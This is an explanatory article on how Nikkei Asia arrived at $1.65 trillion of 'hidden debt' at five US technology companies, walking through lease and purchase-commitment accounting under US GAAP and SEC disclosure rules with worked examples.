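# How Nikkei Asia counted $1.65 trillion of off-balance-sheet AI commitments at five US technology companies

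## What Nikkei published and how a balance sheet works

On July 21, 2026, Nikkei Asia, the English-language news service of the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei, published a study of how five large US technology companies are paying for artificial intelligence: Alphabet (the owner of Google), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn* (2026), by the reporter Kohei Yamada, estimated that the companies had $1.65 trillion of "hidden debt" that does not appear on their balance sheets, the statements in which companies list what they own and what they owe. Yamada found roughly $1.35 trillion of debt on the balance sheets themselves.

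Yamada wrote that the hidden part had grown eightfold in four years, which puts the starting point at about $200 billion. It was especially high at Meta, at about $420 billion. As Yamada described it, the total consists of long-term orders for servers and graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models) that suppliers have not yet delivered, and leases on data centers that are not yet operating. Oracle has signed many such leases with outside operators for Stargate, the data center project it is building with OpenAI.

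Yamada wrote little about the method. Nikkei examined "recent financial statements and other materials", the totals refer to "the most recent quarter", and the data "includes some estimates". Kam Leung, who writes for the financial-data company Finterm, paid to read the full article and still had to work out the sum by trial and error. In *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, Leung (2026) added up every lease that had not begun and every commitment to buy or build in the companies' public filings, and arrived at $1.6507 trillion. The match is so close that Nikkei very likely added the same items, though it has not stated its method. If Leung is right, the count is broader than Yamada described, because the purchase commitments in the filings cover energy, inventory, media content and other goods and services as well as GPUs and servers. Some of the $1.65 trillion would therefore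 have little to do with AI.

The total quickly became outdated. Yamada had warned that every company except Oracle would begin reporting new quarterly results the next day and that the figures might rise. Alphabet's next filing raised the total to $2.14 trillion, by Leung's count.

"Hidden" is a strong word for contracts that the companies disclose in the notes to their quarterly statements. Yamada called this "a legitimate practice under accounting rules" and warned only that retail investors may fail to notice the risk. Some who repeated the story dropped that qualification. Ted (2026), in *Exposé Reveals Big Tech is Hiding From Investors the True Amount*, wrote of "questionable practices" meant to conceal borrowing, and acknowledged only later in the article that the rules allow them. Ted also reported that all five companies declined to comment to Nikkei. Yamada's opening sentence describes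 the hidden debt as "exceeding actual debt", which suggests that the two are different. A more neutral name for what Nikkei counted is off-balance-sheet commitments, meaning signed obligations to pay in future that a company discloses in its notes but has not yet recorded as liabilities.

### Assets, liabilities and equity

Whether $1.65 trillion off the balance sheet is alarming, or even odd, depends on what a balance sheet is for. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of listed companies, explains the basics in the SEC's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007). Assets are things of value that a company owns, such as cash, buildings, trucks and patents. Liabilities are what it owes to others. Shareholders' equity is whatever would be left for the owners if the company sold all its assets and paid off all its liabilities. The three always satisfy one equation:

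assets = liabilities + shareholders' equity

Because equity is the remainder, the two sides always match. When a company borrows $100, it gains $100 of cash on the left and $100 of liabilities on the right, and its equity stays the same.

Liabilities include more than loans. The SEC's examples include unpaid supplier bills, wages, taxes, pollution cleanup costs, and goods or services the company still owes customers. In everyday finance, "debt" sometimes means only borrowings (money received and owed back, usually with interest) and sometimes all liabilities. In the same guide, the SEC describes the debt-to-equity ratio as comparing "total debt" with equity, then tells readers to calculate it from total liabilities. This ambiguity matters because Leung could reproduce Nikkei's $1.35 trillion only by counting every liability as debt.

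A balance sheet also shows a company's position on a single date, such as March 31, and leaves out what will flow in and out afterwards. A company may be certain to pay its staff an enormous amount next year, but those wages are not a liability today because the staff have not yet done the work.

### When a promise becomes a liability

The same reasoning applies to contracts. US listed companies follow US GAAP (generally accepted accounting principles), which the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes. For many years the FASB defined liabilities as future sacrifices that arise from "present obligations" and result from "past transactions or events". *Definition of a Liability* (2007), a paper from a joint project between the FASB and its international counterpart, the IASB, includes this wording and offers a draft replacement. In the draft, "present" means that both the burden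 and the obligation must exist on the date of the financial statements.

The board has since rewritten its definitions, but the word "present" is still essential to them. FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2021) defines an asset as "a present right of an entity to an economic benefit" and a liability as a present obligation to transfer an economic benefit. An item that meets one of these definitions does not automatically go on the balance sheet. The board leaves the decision of when to record it to other rules, which is why leases can have their own timetable.

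A signed contract usually becomes a present obligation when the other side has done its part. The textbook chapter *Accounting for Contingencies* gives the example of a company that has ordered a truck. The company owes nothing until the dealer delivers the truck, so until then the bookkeeper makes no entry and the company describes the commitment in its notes instead. Accountants call a contract that neither side has yet carried out "executory".

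A small firm can show how this works. Suppose its owners have put in $50 of cash and it owes nothing. In one week it does the following:

- On Monday it borrows $100 from a bank.
- On Tuesday it signs a lease on a building that is still going up. It will move in next year and pay $100 of rent in all over the term of the lease.
- On Wednesday it orders $100 of machines, which the maker will deliver next spring and which the firm will pay for soon after they arrive.

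By Wednesday evening the firm has promised to pay out $300, excluding interest. Its balance sheet that evening has the same figures as on Monday evening, with $150 of assets (all cash), $100 of liabilities and $50 of equity.

| Contract | What the other side has done | On the balance sheet today | In the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 bank loan | Handed over the cash | $100 liability and $100 of cash | Interest rate and due dates |
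| Lease with $100 of rent, starting next year | Nothing the firm can use yet | No entry | $100 of future rent |
| $100 order for machines | Nothing delivered yet | No entry | $100 purchase commitment |

(A very small firm might not publish notes at all. The last column is what a listed company would disclose if the sums were large enough to matter to investors.)

A reporter who applied Nikkei's method to this firm would find $200 of hidden debt, compared with $100 of actual debt. The arithmetic would be correct, and the firm would have broken no rules.

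The two missing contracts affect the balance sheet differently. When the building opens, the firm will record a lease liability and an asset for the right to use the space. The liability will be somewhat less than $100 because accountants discount rent that is due years ahead. When the machines are delivered, the firm will record $100 of machines and a $100 bill, which disappears once the firm pays it with the cash it borrowed on Monday. The order therefore adds to the firm's liabilities only for the weeks between delivery and payment, and it leads to new borrowing only if the firm has to raise new money to pay the bill.

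Ma (2026), in *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever*, summarized the Nikkei study and added that a large share of these off-balance-sheet commitments will sooner or later "become official", especially once the data centers open. That describes leases fairly but is only partly true of purchases, because the lasting addition to the balance sheet may be servers that the company has already paid for.

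### The notes, the 10-Q and the 10-K

The notes to financial statements, also called footnotes, are explanations that, under the FASB's framework, amplify or complement the figures in the statements. They can run to many pages, and a reader who looks only at the balance sheet will miss them. Yamada's worry about retail investors has some merit. When the SEC urged beginners in 2007 to read the footnotes, it highlighted accounting policies, income taxes, pensions and stock options, but not leases that have yet to begin or orders that have yet to arrive.

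US listed companies publish their statements and notes in two main filings with the SEC. The 10-K is the annual report, and an outside auditor must audit its financial statements. The 10-Q is a shorter, unaudited report filed after each of the first three quarters of the financial year. Both include management's discussion and analysis, in which executives explain the results. The SEC describes this section as management's chance to tell investors "what the financial statements show and do not show", including trends reasonably likely to shape the company's future. Anyone can read these filings for free on the SEC's website, which is how Leung could check Nikkei's total without Nikkei's help.

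The filing calendar makes "the most recent quarter" a looser phrase than it sounds. Financial years do not all end in December. Oracle's ends in May, so Yamada's figure for Oracle, $273.3 billion, is for the end of May, while the other four companies had last reported for the end of March. Nor does every 10-Q update every number in the last 10-K. In Leung's reconstruction Microsoft's leases date from March 2026 but its purchase commitments from June 2025, the end of its previous financial year, nine months earlier. The $1.65 trillion is therefore a sum of disclosures from several dates. (The version of Yamada's opening that appears in MacroBusiness' *AI CDO anyone?* (2026) has the eightfold growth taking "roughly four years", which suits such data better than a flat four.)

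### Why the companies sign so far ahead

The sums have become so large partly because a large data center takes years to plan, build and connect to the power grid. A company that wants computing capacity in 2028 has to commit itself well before then, and until the assets are delivered, the commitments appear in the notes. If a company builds at a steady pace, old commitments move onto the balance sheet about as fast as new ones are added, but unfinished contracts accumulate when its building program is growing several times over. One would expect an eightfold rise in four years during a building boom, whether or not anyone wanted to hide the sums.

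A single data center also costs billions of dollars, sometimes tens of billions, and Yamada wrote that technology companies often lease from operators "to keep initial costs down". In some of these arrangements, the operator supplies the land, buildings and power equipment, and the technology company pays rent over a long term. The operator has to finance construction, while the tenant spreads the cost over the years it uses the site.

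The companies have reason to spread the cost over time. They are investing more than they used to, and the Bank for International Settlements, an institution in Basel that serves the world's central banks, noted in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) that borrowing pays for a rising share of that investment, mostly through corporate bonds. A lease lets a company add capacity without selling another bond now. But the credit rating agency Moody's warned in February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, that although leasing reduces the investment needed up front, commitments on this scale severely limit a company's flexibility, especially if conditions in the AI industry change quickly.

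The companies expect their customers to cover the payments. Citing Nikkei, Jowi Morales reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI tech companies have ‘hidden debt’ worth around $1.65 trillion, report claims* that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft have a combined backlog of $1.45 trillion, which is revenue that customers have contracted to pay but the companies have not yet earned. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told Nikkei that Amazon's investments are "not speculative". Most backlog is also off the balance sheet, again because the seller has not yet delivered. If a cloud company has promised to rent a data center and its customers have promised to rent computing power inside it, the company may have almost nothing on its balance sheet for either promise until the building opens.

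## Leases signed but not yet begun

Of the two contracts the small firm signed that are not on its balance sheet, only the lease will create a lasting liability. The FASB issued the current lease standard, ASC 842, in 2016, and listed companies adopted it around 2019. Under the previous standard, a tenant could keep many leases off the balance sheet for their full term. Most leases now go on it, and *Accounting for Leases Under ASC 842*, by the accounting firm BDO, describes this as the most significant change for tenants. A lease still stays off the balance sheet between signing and the date the tenant gets access, which can take years if the lease is for a data center that hasn't been built.

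### From signing to commencement

Under ASC 842, a contract is a lease if it gives the customer control over the use of an identified asset for a period of time in exchange for payment. The customer has control if it gets substantially all the economic benefit of using the asset and decides how and for what purpose to use it. A contract for the whole of a particular data center is usually a lease, but a contract for a set amount of computing power usually isn't, because the supplier can choose which servers to provide it from and so no particular asset is identified. In that case the customer is buying a service, and its commitment belongs with its other purchase commitments.

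The accounting for a lease depends on two dates, inception and commencement. Deloitte's *8.4 Recognition and Measurement*, a chapter of the accounting firm's guide to the standard, defines inception as the date when the parties agree on the terms and the contract creates enforceable rights and obligations. Commencement is the date when the landlord makes the asset available for the tenant to use. At inception the tenant determines whether the contract is a lease but records nothing. At commencement it records a lease liability for the rent it still has to pay and a right-of-use asset for its right to occupy the building over the term.

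The reasoning for the delay is the same as for the undelivered truck. The contract is enforceable from signing, but the tenant will usually owe no rent if the landlord never finishes the building, so BDO says the tenant's financial obligation begins when the lease commences. Recording the lease at signing would also mean recording an asset, the right to use a building that may not exist yet. Both sides of the balance sheet would grow by about the same amount, and equity would not change.

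A rent-free period does not delay commencement. In one of Deloitte's examples, a retailer signs a ten-year lease with a stated start date of June 30, when the shop opens and rent begins. The landlord lets the retailer in on March 1 to fit out the space, so for accounting purposes the lease commences then. The same would apply to a technology company that takes over a finished shell and spends months installing its own equipment. Commencement can therefore come well before a data center starts operating, as BTW Media, a technology news site, pointed out in an analysis of Microsoft's leases. On a campus with several buildings, each building may have its own commencement date even if one master agreement covers them all, and the tenant then records the liability in stages.

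Under Subtopic 842-40, a tenant that controls a building during construction has to record it before the lease begins. A tenant has control if, for example, it has the right to buy the half-finished building at any point, or if the landlord can demand payment for the work done so far and has no alternative use for the building. The tenant then accounts for the construction as if it were the owner, recording the unfinished building as an asset and the landlord's spending on it as a liability. Once the building is complete, the parties test whether the tenant has in effect sold it to the landlord and leased it back. Choosing the design does not by itself give the tenant control, but large technology companies often order data centers to their own specifications, so their accountants have to check these conditions for each contract.

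A tenant can also face a loss on a lease before it begins. If demand for computing power collapses, for example, the rent on an unfinished data center might exceed any benefit the tenant expects from it. The FASB decided that the tenant should then refer to the rules on contingencies (Topic 450), which might require it to record a loss. Deloitte notes that the board did not intend ASC 842 to specify when those rules apply, and advises companies to consult their accountants. Investors might therefore get less warning of such a loss from the balance sheet than they would expect.

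In all other cases, readers of a filing have to rely on the notes. ASC 842 requires tenants to disclose information about leases "that have not yet commenced but that create significant rights and obligations". Deloitte's *Hindsight Is 2020*, a review of the first year of disclosures under the standard, adds that tenants must include the nature of any involvement in building or designing the asset. The standard gives no formula for a dollar total, so companies have some freedom in how they calculate the figures that Nikkei appears to have added up.

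### A $15 billion lease, step by step

Suppose a company agrees to rent a data center for $1 billion a year for 15 years, and pays at the end of each year. The rent adds up to $15 billion, which is the undiscounted figure. At commencement the company records only the present value of the rent, because a payment due in 15 years is less of a burden than one due tomorrow. At an interest rate of 5%, the last $1 billion is worth about $0.48 billion on the day the lease begins. For a level annual payment *P*, an interest rate *r* and *n* years, the present value of all the payments is:

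present value = *P* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) / *r*

With *P* = $1 billion, *r* = 0.05 and *n* = 15, this gives $10.38 billion. The other $4.62 billion is interest that will build up over the term.

During the first year the liability grows by 5%, or $0.52 billion, and then falls by $1 billion when the company pays the rent. It ends the year at $9.90 billion. How the asset changes depends on which of two classes the lease belongs to.

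| Date | What the company records | Lease liability | Right-of-use asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Nothing, but it discloses $15 billion in the notes | $0 | $0 |
| Commencement | A liability and an asset of equal size | $10.38 billion | $10.38 billion |
| One year later, if an operating lease | $1 billion of rent paid and $1 billion of lease cost | $9.90 billion | $9.90 billion |
| One year later, if a finance lease | $1 billion of rent paid, $0.52 billion of interest and $0.69 billion of amortization | $9.90 billion | $9.69 billion |

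(Amortization spreads the cost of the asset over the years of use, here $10.38 billion over 15 years. The example leaves out legal fees, advance rent and contributions from the landlord, which would change the asset at commencement.)

The opening liability depends a good deal on the interest rate, and at 7% it would be $9.1 billion. Under the standard, the tenant must use the rate built into the lease if it can readily work that out, and otherwise the rate it would pay to borrow against collateral over a similar term. A tenant that lenders consider risky therefore records a smaller liability than a safe one for the same rent. The tenant must also use information from the commencement date, so nobody knows today what liability a lease beginning in 2030 will produce.

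The $10.38 billion is the value of the payments on the day the building opens. If it opens three years after signing, a second discount reduces their value on the day of signing to about $9 billion, or 60% of the $15 billion in the notes.

The lease note in Microsoft's 10-K for the year to June 2026 shows how much discounting can reduce a lease liability. The finance leases that had already begun required $89.7 billion of future payments, but Microsoft recorded a liability of $66.6 billion for them, about 74% as much. These leases had an average of 13 years left and an average discount rate of 4.5%. For operating leases, which had an average of only six years left, the liability was 89% of the payments. Data center leases that have yet to begin are probably more like the finance leases, so a quarter to a third of their face value will likely never appear as a liability.

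### Operating and finance leases

A finance lease is close to buying the asset with borrowed money, while an operating lease is closer to ordinary renting. Under ASC 842 a lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of five conditions:

- Ownership passes to the tenant by the end of the term.
- The tenant has an option to buy the asset and is reasonably certain to use it.
- The term covers the major part of the asset's remaining economic life.
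- The present value of the payments, including any value that the tenant guarantees the asset will have at the end, amounts to substantially all of the asset's fair value.
- The asset is so specialized that the landlord will have no alternative use for it afterwards.

Under the standard, companies can reasonably read "major part" as 75% and "substantially all" as 90%. A lease that meets none of the conditions is an operating lease.

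Whether a lease is classed as operating or finance affects how its cost is spread over time, but not the size of the liability at commencement. In the example, the operating lease costs $1 billion every year. The finance lease costs $1.21 billion in the first year, when the liability and the interest on it are largest, and about $0.74 billion in the last. Both cost $15 billion over 15 years.

The type of lease also affects where a reader finds it. Before ASC 842, operating leases stayed off the balance sheet. Tenants now record them there but otherwise account for them much as before (KPMG, 2021). Operating leases usually have their own lines. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the quarter to March, lists $15.5 billion of operating lease assets and $13 billion of operating lease liabilities due after more than a year. Finance leases can be harder to spot. Microsoft includes the assets in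 property and equipment and most of the liability in "other long-term liabilities", where finance leases made up $62.3 billion of the $65.1 billion total at the end of June 2026. Microsoft separates them out only in its lease note, although it owed more on them than the $40.3 billion it listed as long-term debt.

### Microsoft's 25-year data centers

Whether a lease is classed as a finance lease or an operating lease depends on estimates, and changing one estimate can move billions of dollars from one reported figure to another. On Microsoft's earnings call of July 29, 2026, eight days after the Nikkei study, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said the company was raising the estimated useful life of its buildings, including data centers and offices, from 15 years to 25, effective July 1, the start of its new financial year. Hood attributed the change to Microsoft's operating history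 and the way it expects to use the buildings. She expected only a minimal benefit to operating income in the first year, but said that more of the company's future data center leases would be operating leases.

The third condition explains why. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a building that lasts 15 years, so it is a finance lease. If the building lasts 25 years, the same lease covers only 60% of its life. With a threshold of 75%, any lease longer than 11¼ years on a new building used to meet this condition, and now it takes one longer than 18¾ years. Some leases in between will still be finance leases because they meet another condition, such as the one on fair value. (Strictly, the test uses a building's economic life and depreciation uses the owner's estimate of its useful life. Companies tend to keep the two consistent, and Hood's explanation implies that Microsoft does.)

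Microsoft includes new finance leases in its capital expenditures but leaves out operating leases. Hood therefore lowered the company's expected capital expenditures for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion. The earlier figure was $190 billion, according to the Morningstar analyst Dan Romanoff, quoted in CFO Dive. Hood said the company's investment expectations had not otherwise changed, and BTW Media stressed that the lower figure does not mean Microsoft has cut $15 billion of buildings from its plans.

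Investors could learn this only from the call or its transcript, because Microsoft's 10-K for the year to June 2026 does not mention it. The accounting policies in the filing still give buildings and improvements a life of "five to 15 years", which was correct on June 30, and the notes on property and leases do not mention 25 years either.

The change makes Microsoft appear to spend less on one measure, but it may also reduce the company's free cash flow, which Microsoft calculates as cash from operations minus payments for property and equipment. All the rent on an operating lease is deducted from cash from operations. With a finance lease, only the interest is deducted there, because the rest of the payment counts as debt repayment and appears under financing. In the first year of the $15 billion lease, free cash flow would fall by $1 billion with an operating lease and by $0.52 billion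 with a finance lease. The effect will build up slowly as the buildings open.

In October, Microsoft reported results for the first quarter under the new estimate. Capital expenditures were $45.2 billion, up 30% from a year earlier, and cash spending on property and equipment grew faster. Cailian Press (财联社), in *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), reported that Microsoft attributed the difference to the timing of payments and a lower share of finance leases. In July, Hood had forecast more than $50 billion for the quarter with the reclassification already included, so the new estimate alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Microsoft now expects about $170 billion for the calendar year, according to Lu Hanzhi (陆涵之) in *微软最新财报出炉* (2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

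None of this affects Nikkei's total, because both classes of lease go on the balance sheet only when they begin, and the new estimate doesn't change the rent or the start date.

### What the disclosed figure covers

In two sentences near the end of its 2026 lease note, Microsoft disclosed $329.1 billion of leases that had "not yet commenced", a sum larger than its total recorded liabilities. It said the leases were mainly for data centers and would begin between the financial years 2027 and 2033, with terms of one to 20 years.

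Microsoft's $329.1 billion is undiscounted. The company did not specify this in the note, but a table of contractual obligations elsewhere in the filing lists $443.5 billion for all leases, including interest. Subtracting the $114.4 billion of payments on leases that had already begun leaves $329.1 billion. The same subtraction for the next financial year leaves about $19 billion, so around 6% of the $329.1 billion falls due by June 2027.

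BTW Media cautioned that part of the total is less certain, because Microsoft wrote that some of the arrangements depend on "certain contractual conditions being met". The equivalent note a year earlier, in the *Financial Statements and Supplementary Data* of Microsoft's 2025 10-K, did not include this wording. The figure was then $92.7 billion. Microsoft did not say how much of the new total is conditional. BTW Media also warned against reading the $236.4 billion increase as the value of new contracts, because leases drop out of the figure when they begin and the company may revise or cancel others. Microsoft added $29.2 billion of right-of-use assets during the year. Many of these presumably came from leases in the 2025 figure, so new signings probably exceeded the increase.

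Other things make a figure like this too low as a measure of what a company may end up paying. Optional renewals are one. A tenant counts the rent for an extension only if it is reasonably certain to extend, so a 15-year lease with an option for five more years normally counts as 15 years of rent. This seems right for a measure of obligations, since the tenant can walk away. It is less informative about likely spending, because a company that has filled a building with its own equipment may find it expensive to leave. (A tenant may also have the right to end a lease early, and then counts the later years only if it is reasonably certain to stay.)

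Variable charges are another omission. In Deloitte's most extreme example, a shop whose only rent is 2% of its sales records no lease liability, even though it will pay something every year for ten years. Data center leases normally have a large fixed rent, but the tenant may also pay for the electricity it uses and for a share of taxes and maintenance. The liability leaves out charges that depend on use, and companies have little reason to include them in the figure for leases that have not begun. Services such as security and repairs may also be missing, because Microsoft, for one, generally accounts for them separately from the rent. The electricity bill for a building full of AI chips can be very large. If the company has signed its own contract to buy the power, the notes may still list that commitment, but under purchases.

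## Commitments to buy chips, servers and power

Companies usually account for data center chips, servers and power as purchases rather than leases. A company typically pays the supplier within a few weeks or months of receiving servers, and it records a long electricity contract one bill at a time.

### Why an unfilled order is not a liability

An unfilled order, like the one for the truck, is an executory contract. US GAAP doesn't define the term, but Deloitte's *2.2 Scope*, part of the firm's guide to contingencies, gives two definitions from other sources. In an unfinished project, the Emerging Issues Task Force, which settles narrow accounting questions for the FASB, applied the term to any contract under which either side still has something to do. The international standard IAS 37 limits it to contracts under which neither side has done anything, or both have done part of what they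 owe, to an equal extent.

The international definition helps explain why the buyer records no liability. While both sides have carried out the contract to the same extent, neither owes the other anything. The buyer has an asset (its claim to the goods) if it pays before delivery, and a liability if it receives the goods before paying.

The contract itself is also worth little on the day the parties sign it. Deloitte explains that each side expects benefits at least equal to its costs. An order for servers at the market price therefore gives the buyer a right and a duty of about equal value, and recording both would leave equity unchanged, as with the lease on an unfinished building. International rules normally lead to the same result, according to the eCampusOntario textbook chapter *12.6 Commitments and Guarantees*.

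### One server order, step by step

Suppose a company orders $100 million of AI servers for delivery in 15 months and pays a 20% deposit soon after signing.

| Step | What the company records | Liability afterwards | Still to pay, off the balance sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Nothing | $0 | $100 million |
| Deposit | $20 million moves from cash to prepayments, another asset | $0 | $80 million |
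| Delivery | $100 million of servers replaces the $20 million prepayment | $80 million | $0 |
| Invoice | The $80 million moves from accrued expenses to accounts payable | $80 million | $0 |
| Payment | $80 million of cash leaves the company | $0 | $0 |

Delivery here happens when the company takes control of the servers, which under some contracts is when they leave the supplier's dock. The company already owes the money when the invoice arrives, so the invoice changes only how the liability is labelled. The company must record the full contract amount even if it thinks the supplier would settle for less. Depreciation, the gradual charging of the servers' cost against profit, starts later, when the servers are ready for use. At the end of March 2026, Alphabet's balance sheet included $108.6 billion of assets not yet in service, $30 billion more than three months earlier.

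Alphabet's accounts also indicate roughly how long the liability lasts. The company paid $35.7 billion for property and equipment in the first quarter of 2026, and at the end of the quarter it still owed $24.1 billion for property and equipment it had already recorded. That is about two months of spending at the same pace, and more than twice what it owed a year earlier. These unpaid bills are already part of Alphabet's total liabilities and are separate from its commitments to future purchases, which were almost ten times as large.

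Contracts for services go through the same steps, but in stages as the work is done. In an example from Deloitte, a maker of glass containers hires a vendor to build an inventory system over 18 months for $1.5 million, and pays $250,000 a quarter for work done to date. The company can end the contract only for cause. It finds that the system lacks essential functions and sends the vendor a notice of breach, and the vendor stops work. The company pays for the work done up to that day and does not record the rest of the $1.5 million as a liability, but it may have to record or disclose a possible loss if the vendor disputes the termination.

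Electricity contracts work similarly. Under a 20-year contract, the company records each month's bill and pays it, and the payments for later years stay in the notes. The exceptions are contracts that count as leases or as derivatives, whose value depends on something else, such as a market price. A company must check for a lease first and then for a derivative, according to KPMG's *Contingencies, commitments and guarantees* (2025), a handbook that reproduces the relevant rules. A contract for the whole output of one power plant, for instance, might be a lease, which would go on the balance sheet when it begins.

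### Losses on orders that have not arrived

A company that has agreed to buy goods at a fixed price still has to pay that price if the market price halves before the goods arrive. Whether it records the loss straight away depends on what it plans to do with the goods.

If the goods on order are inventory, meaning goods to sell or to build into products for sale, the company must record a net loss on a firm purchase commitment before delivery. Suppose it has ordered $100 million of memory chips for its phones, and the same chips now cost $70 million. It would normally record a $30 million loss and a $30 million liability, unless it is protected from the price drop, for example by phone sales already agreed at fixed prices. To be "firm", a commitment must bind both sides, specify the price and timing, and include a penalty for backing out large enough that the deal will probably go through.

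Servers for a company's own data centers are equipment, so this exception does not apply to them. The Emerging Issues Task Force considered a wider rule for loss-making executory contracts but could not agree on one because the subject was so broad. It recommended that the FASB take up the issue. Without such a rule, Deloitte advises, based on comments by SEC staff, that companies generally should not record these losses. They should still consider disclosing the contract if leaving it out would mislead investors.

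For the companies Nikkei studied, the gap in the rules probably matters more than the exception. At the end of March 2026, Microsoft had $1.2 billion of inventories, compared with $283.2 billion of property and equipment. If demand for AI computing collapsed and GPU prices fell, a company with billions of dollars of servers on order would still disclose the order at the contract price. It would normally record no loss until the servers arrived, when the separate rules on equipment that has lost value would apply.

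### What companies have to disclose

SEC rules require listed companies with commitments to include a line for them on the balance sheet. Alphabet and Microsoft both have a line labeled "commitments and contingencies" between liabilities and equity, with no amount beside it. The amounts are in the notes, which follow the FASB's rules, and in management's discussion, which follows the SEC's.

The FASB's rules are in Topic 440 of its codification (ASC 440). Companies must disclose commitments such as those to acquire plant, but the topic does not specify how much detail to give. It is more exacting about unconditional purchase obligations, which are obligations to pay for fixed or minimum quantities at fixed or minimum prices. A common example is a take-or-pay contract, under which the buyer pays a minimum amount even if it takes nothing. As KPMG sets out, the detailed requirements apply only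 if a contract meets three conditions:

- The buyer cannot cancel, or can do so only in narrow circumstances, such as with the seller's permission or by paying a penalty so large that the buyer is reasonably sure to continue.
- The parties negotiated the contract as part of arranging finance for the facilities that will provide the goods or services, or for related costs.
- The contract has more than a year left to run.

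If a contract meets all three conditions and is not on the balance sheet, the buyer must disclose what it is buying and for how long, the total fixed amount it owes, the fixed amount owed in each of the next five years if it can work this out, the nature of any variable charges, and how much it has already bought. The FASB encourages but does not require companies to disclose the interest that would reduce the total to a present value, so purchase commitments, like the lease figures, are normally undiscounted.

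The condition about finance makes more sense for a pipeline or a power plant than for a chip order, because a developer can borrow more easily if a customer has promised to pay for years. A 20-year contract for electricity from a new plant could well meet all three conditions. An order for GPUs due in nine months would fail the third and perhaps the second, and the buyer does not have to investigate whether the supplier used the order to raise money. A company could therefore comply with the detailed part of ASC 440 and leave out much of its spending on chips.

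The SEC used to require more. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, Congress told the commission to improve disclosure of off-balance-sheet transactions. The resulting rule, the SEC's *Disclosure in Management's Discussion and Analysis about Off-Balance Sheet Arrangements* (2003), also required all but small companies to publish a table of contractual obligations, which the act had not asked for. The table had rows for long-term debt, capital leases (now called finance leases), operating leases, purchase obligations and other long-term liabilities, and split the payments into four periods. Accounting rules already required companies to assess the payments in every row except purchase obligations. Some commenters on the draft asked the SEC to exclude ordinary purchase orders or contracts too small to matter, but it rejected both requests.

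In the same rule, the SEC limited the term "off-balance sheet arrangement" to certain guarantees, derivatives and interests in outside entities. Its first draft would have covered any obligation "not fully reflected in the financial statements", which is close to how Nikkei used the idea. The SEC narrowed the definition after several commenters objected that it would cover routine contracts such as leases and minimum purchase commitments. Under the final rule, an ordinary order for servers belonged in the table of obligations but was not an "off-balance sheet arrangement".

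In November 2020 the SEC abolished the table. It gave its reasons in *Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information* (2021), published in the Federal Register. One multinational with hundreds of subsidiaries had complained that the table took a lot of time and that its managers did not use the information to run the business. The SEC also said that companies now gave much of the same information in their financial statements, often in machine-readable form. Opponents objected that investors would have to gather the numbers themselves, and that a single table was especially useful in a crisis such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Two commissioners, Lee and Crenshaw, dissented and criticized the loss of the table, according to *SEC Simplifies MD&A and Related Financial Disclosure Requirements* (2020), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner.

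Companies must now discuss their material cash requirements from known contractual and other obligations, for the next 12 months and for later years. They must state the type of obligation and the period, but the SEC no longer prescribes the categories. The SEC conceded in the Federal Register that some information might be lost, and said accounting rules did not already require companies to assess "certain purchase obligations". The opponents therefore had a good point about purchases, where the table had added most to what accounting rules required. Six years later, investors are trying to add up purchases worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

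Some companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, still publish a table voluntarily. But Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments* warns that the purchase obligations in the notes to a company's annual report may differ from those in management's discussion in the same report, because the SEC's requirements may be broader than the FASB's.

### How Alphabet and Amazon define their commitments

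Companies write their own descriptions of these commitments because there is no standard category to fill in. Alphabet describes its commitments in a paragraph of its 10-Q for March 2026, while Amazon uses a table and footnotes in *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its 2025 accounts.

| | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What it is buying | Production capacity for technical infrastructure and inventory components, energy, and content licenses | Digital media, energy, property and equipment, and software licenses |
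| Length of contract | More than one year left to run | "Long-term", with no minimum given |
| Amount counted | Fixed or guaranteed minimum payments | Fixed payments, and for contracts with variable terms only the minimums or termination penalties |
| What it leaves out | Contracts with a year or less to run | Orders for normal operations that it can generally cancel, and energy contracts with no fixed or minimum volume |
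| When payments fall due | Mostly by 2030 for supplies and content, and up to 2047 for energy | 23% in 2026 and 42% after 2030 |

Both lists include things that have little to do with AI. Alphabet's content licenses presumably cover some programming on its YouTube television services, and its inventory components could go into the phones it sells. Its technical infrastructure runs Google Search and YouTube as well as AI models. Neither company splits its total by type, so a reader cannot subtract the films and software licenses to see how much is for chips and power.

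The one-year limit has a strange effect on Alphabet's figure. When a contract enters its last year, it drops out of the total even if the supplier has delivered nothing and Alphabet has paid nothing. The payments closest to falling due are therefore the ones most likely to be missing. (Payments due within a year under longer contracts still count.)

Amazon's exclusion of cancellable orders may matter more. Its table lists only $19.9 billion of purchase obligations due in 2026 for media, energy, equipment and software, far less than Amazon spends on property and equipment in a year. Amazon probably could still cancel the orders for much of its 2026 equipment or had not yet placed them. Alphabet's total was almost three times Amazon's, but Alphabet had not necessarily promised to buy three times as much.

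The rules also let Microsoft, Meta and Oracle decide what counts as a purchase commitment. Any total for the five companies, including Leung's, therefore combines at least two definitions.

### Minimums, exit fees and variable prices

Some of these contracts are firmer than others. Alphabet says its energy contracts generally include take-or-pay terms and "substantive termination fees". Suppose such a contract requires at least $50 million a year for 20 years, or $1 billion in all, and the buyer can leave at the start for a fee of $300 million. The buyer would probably spend about $1 billion if it needed the power, but could limit its spending to the $300 million fee if it no longer did. A single total for purchase commitments does not show how far apart these two amounts are.

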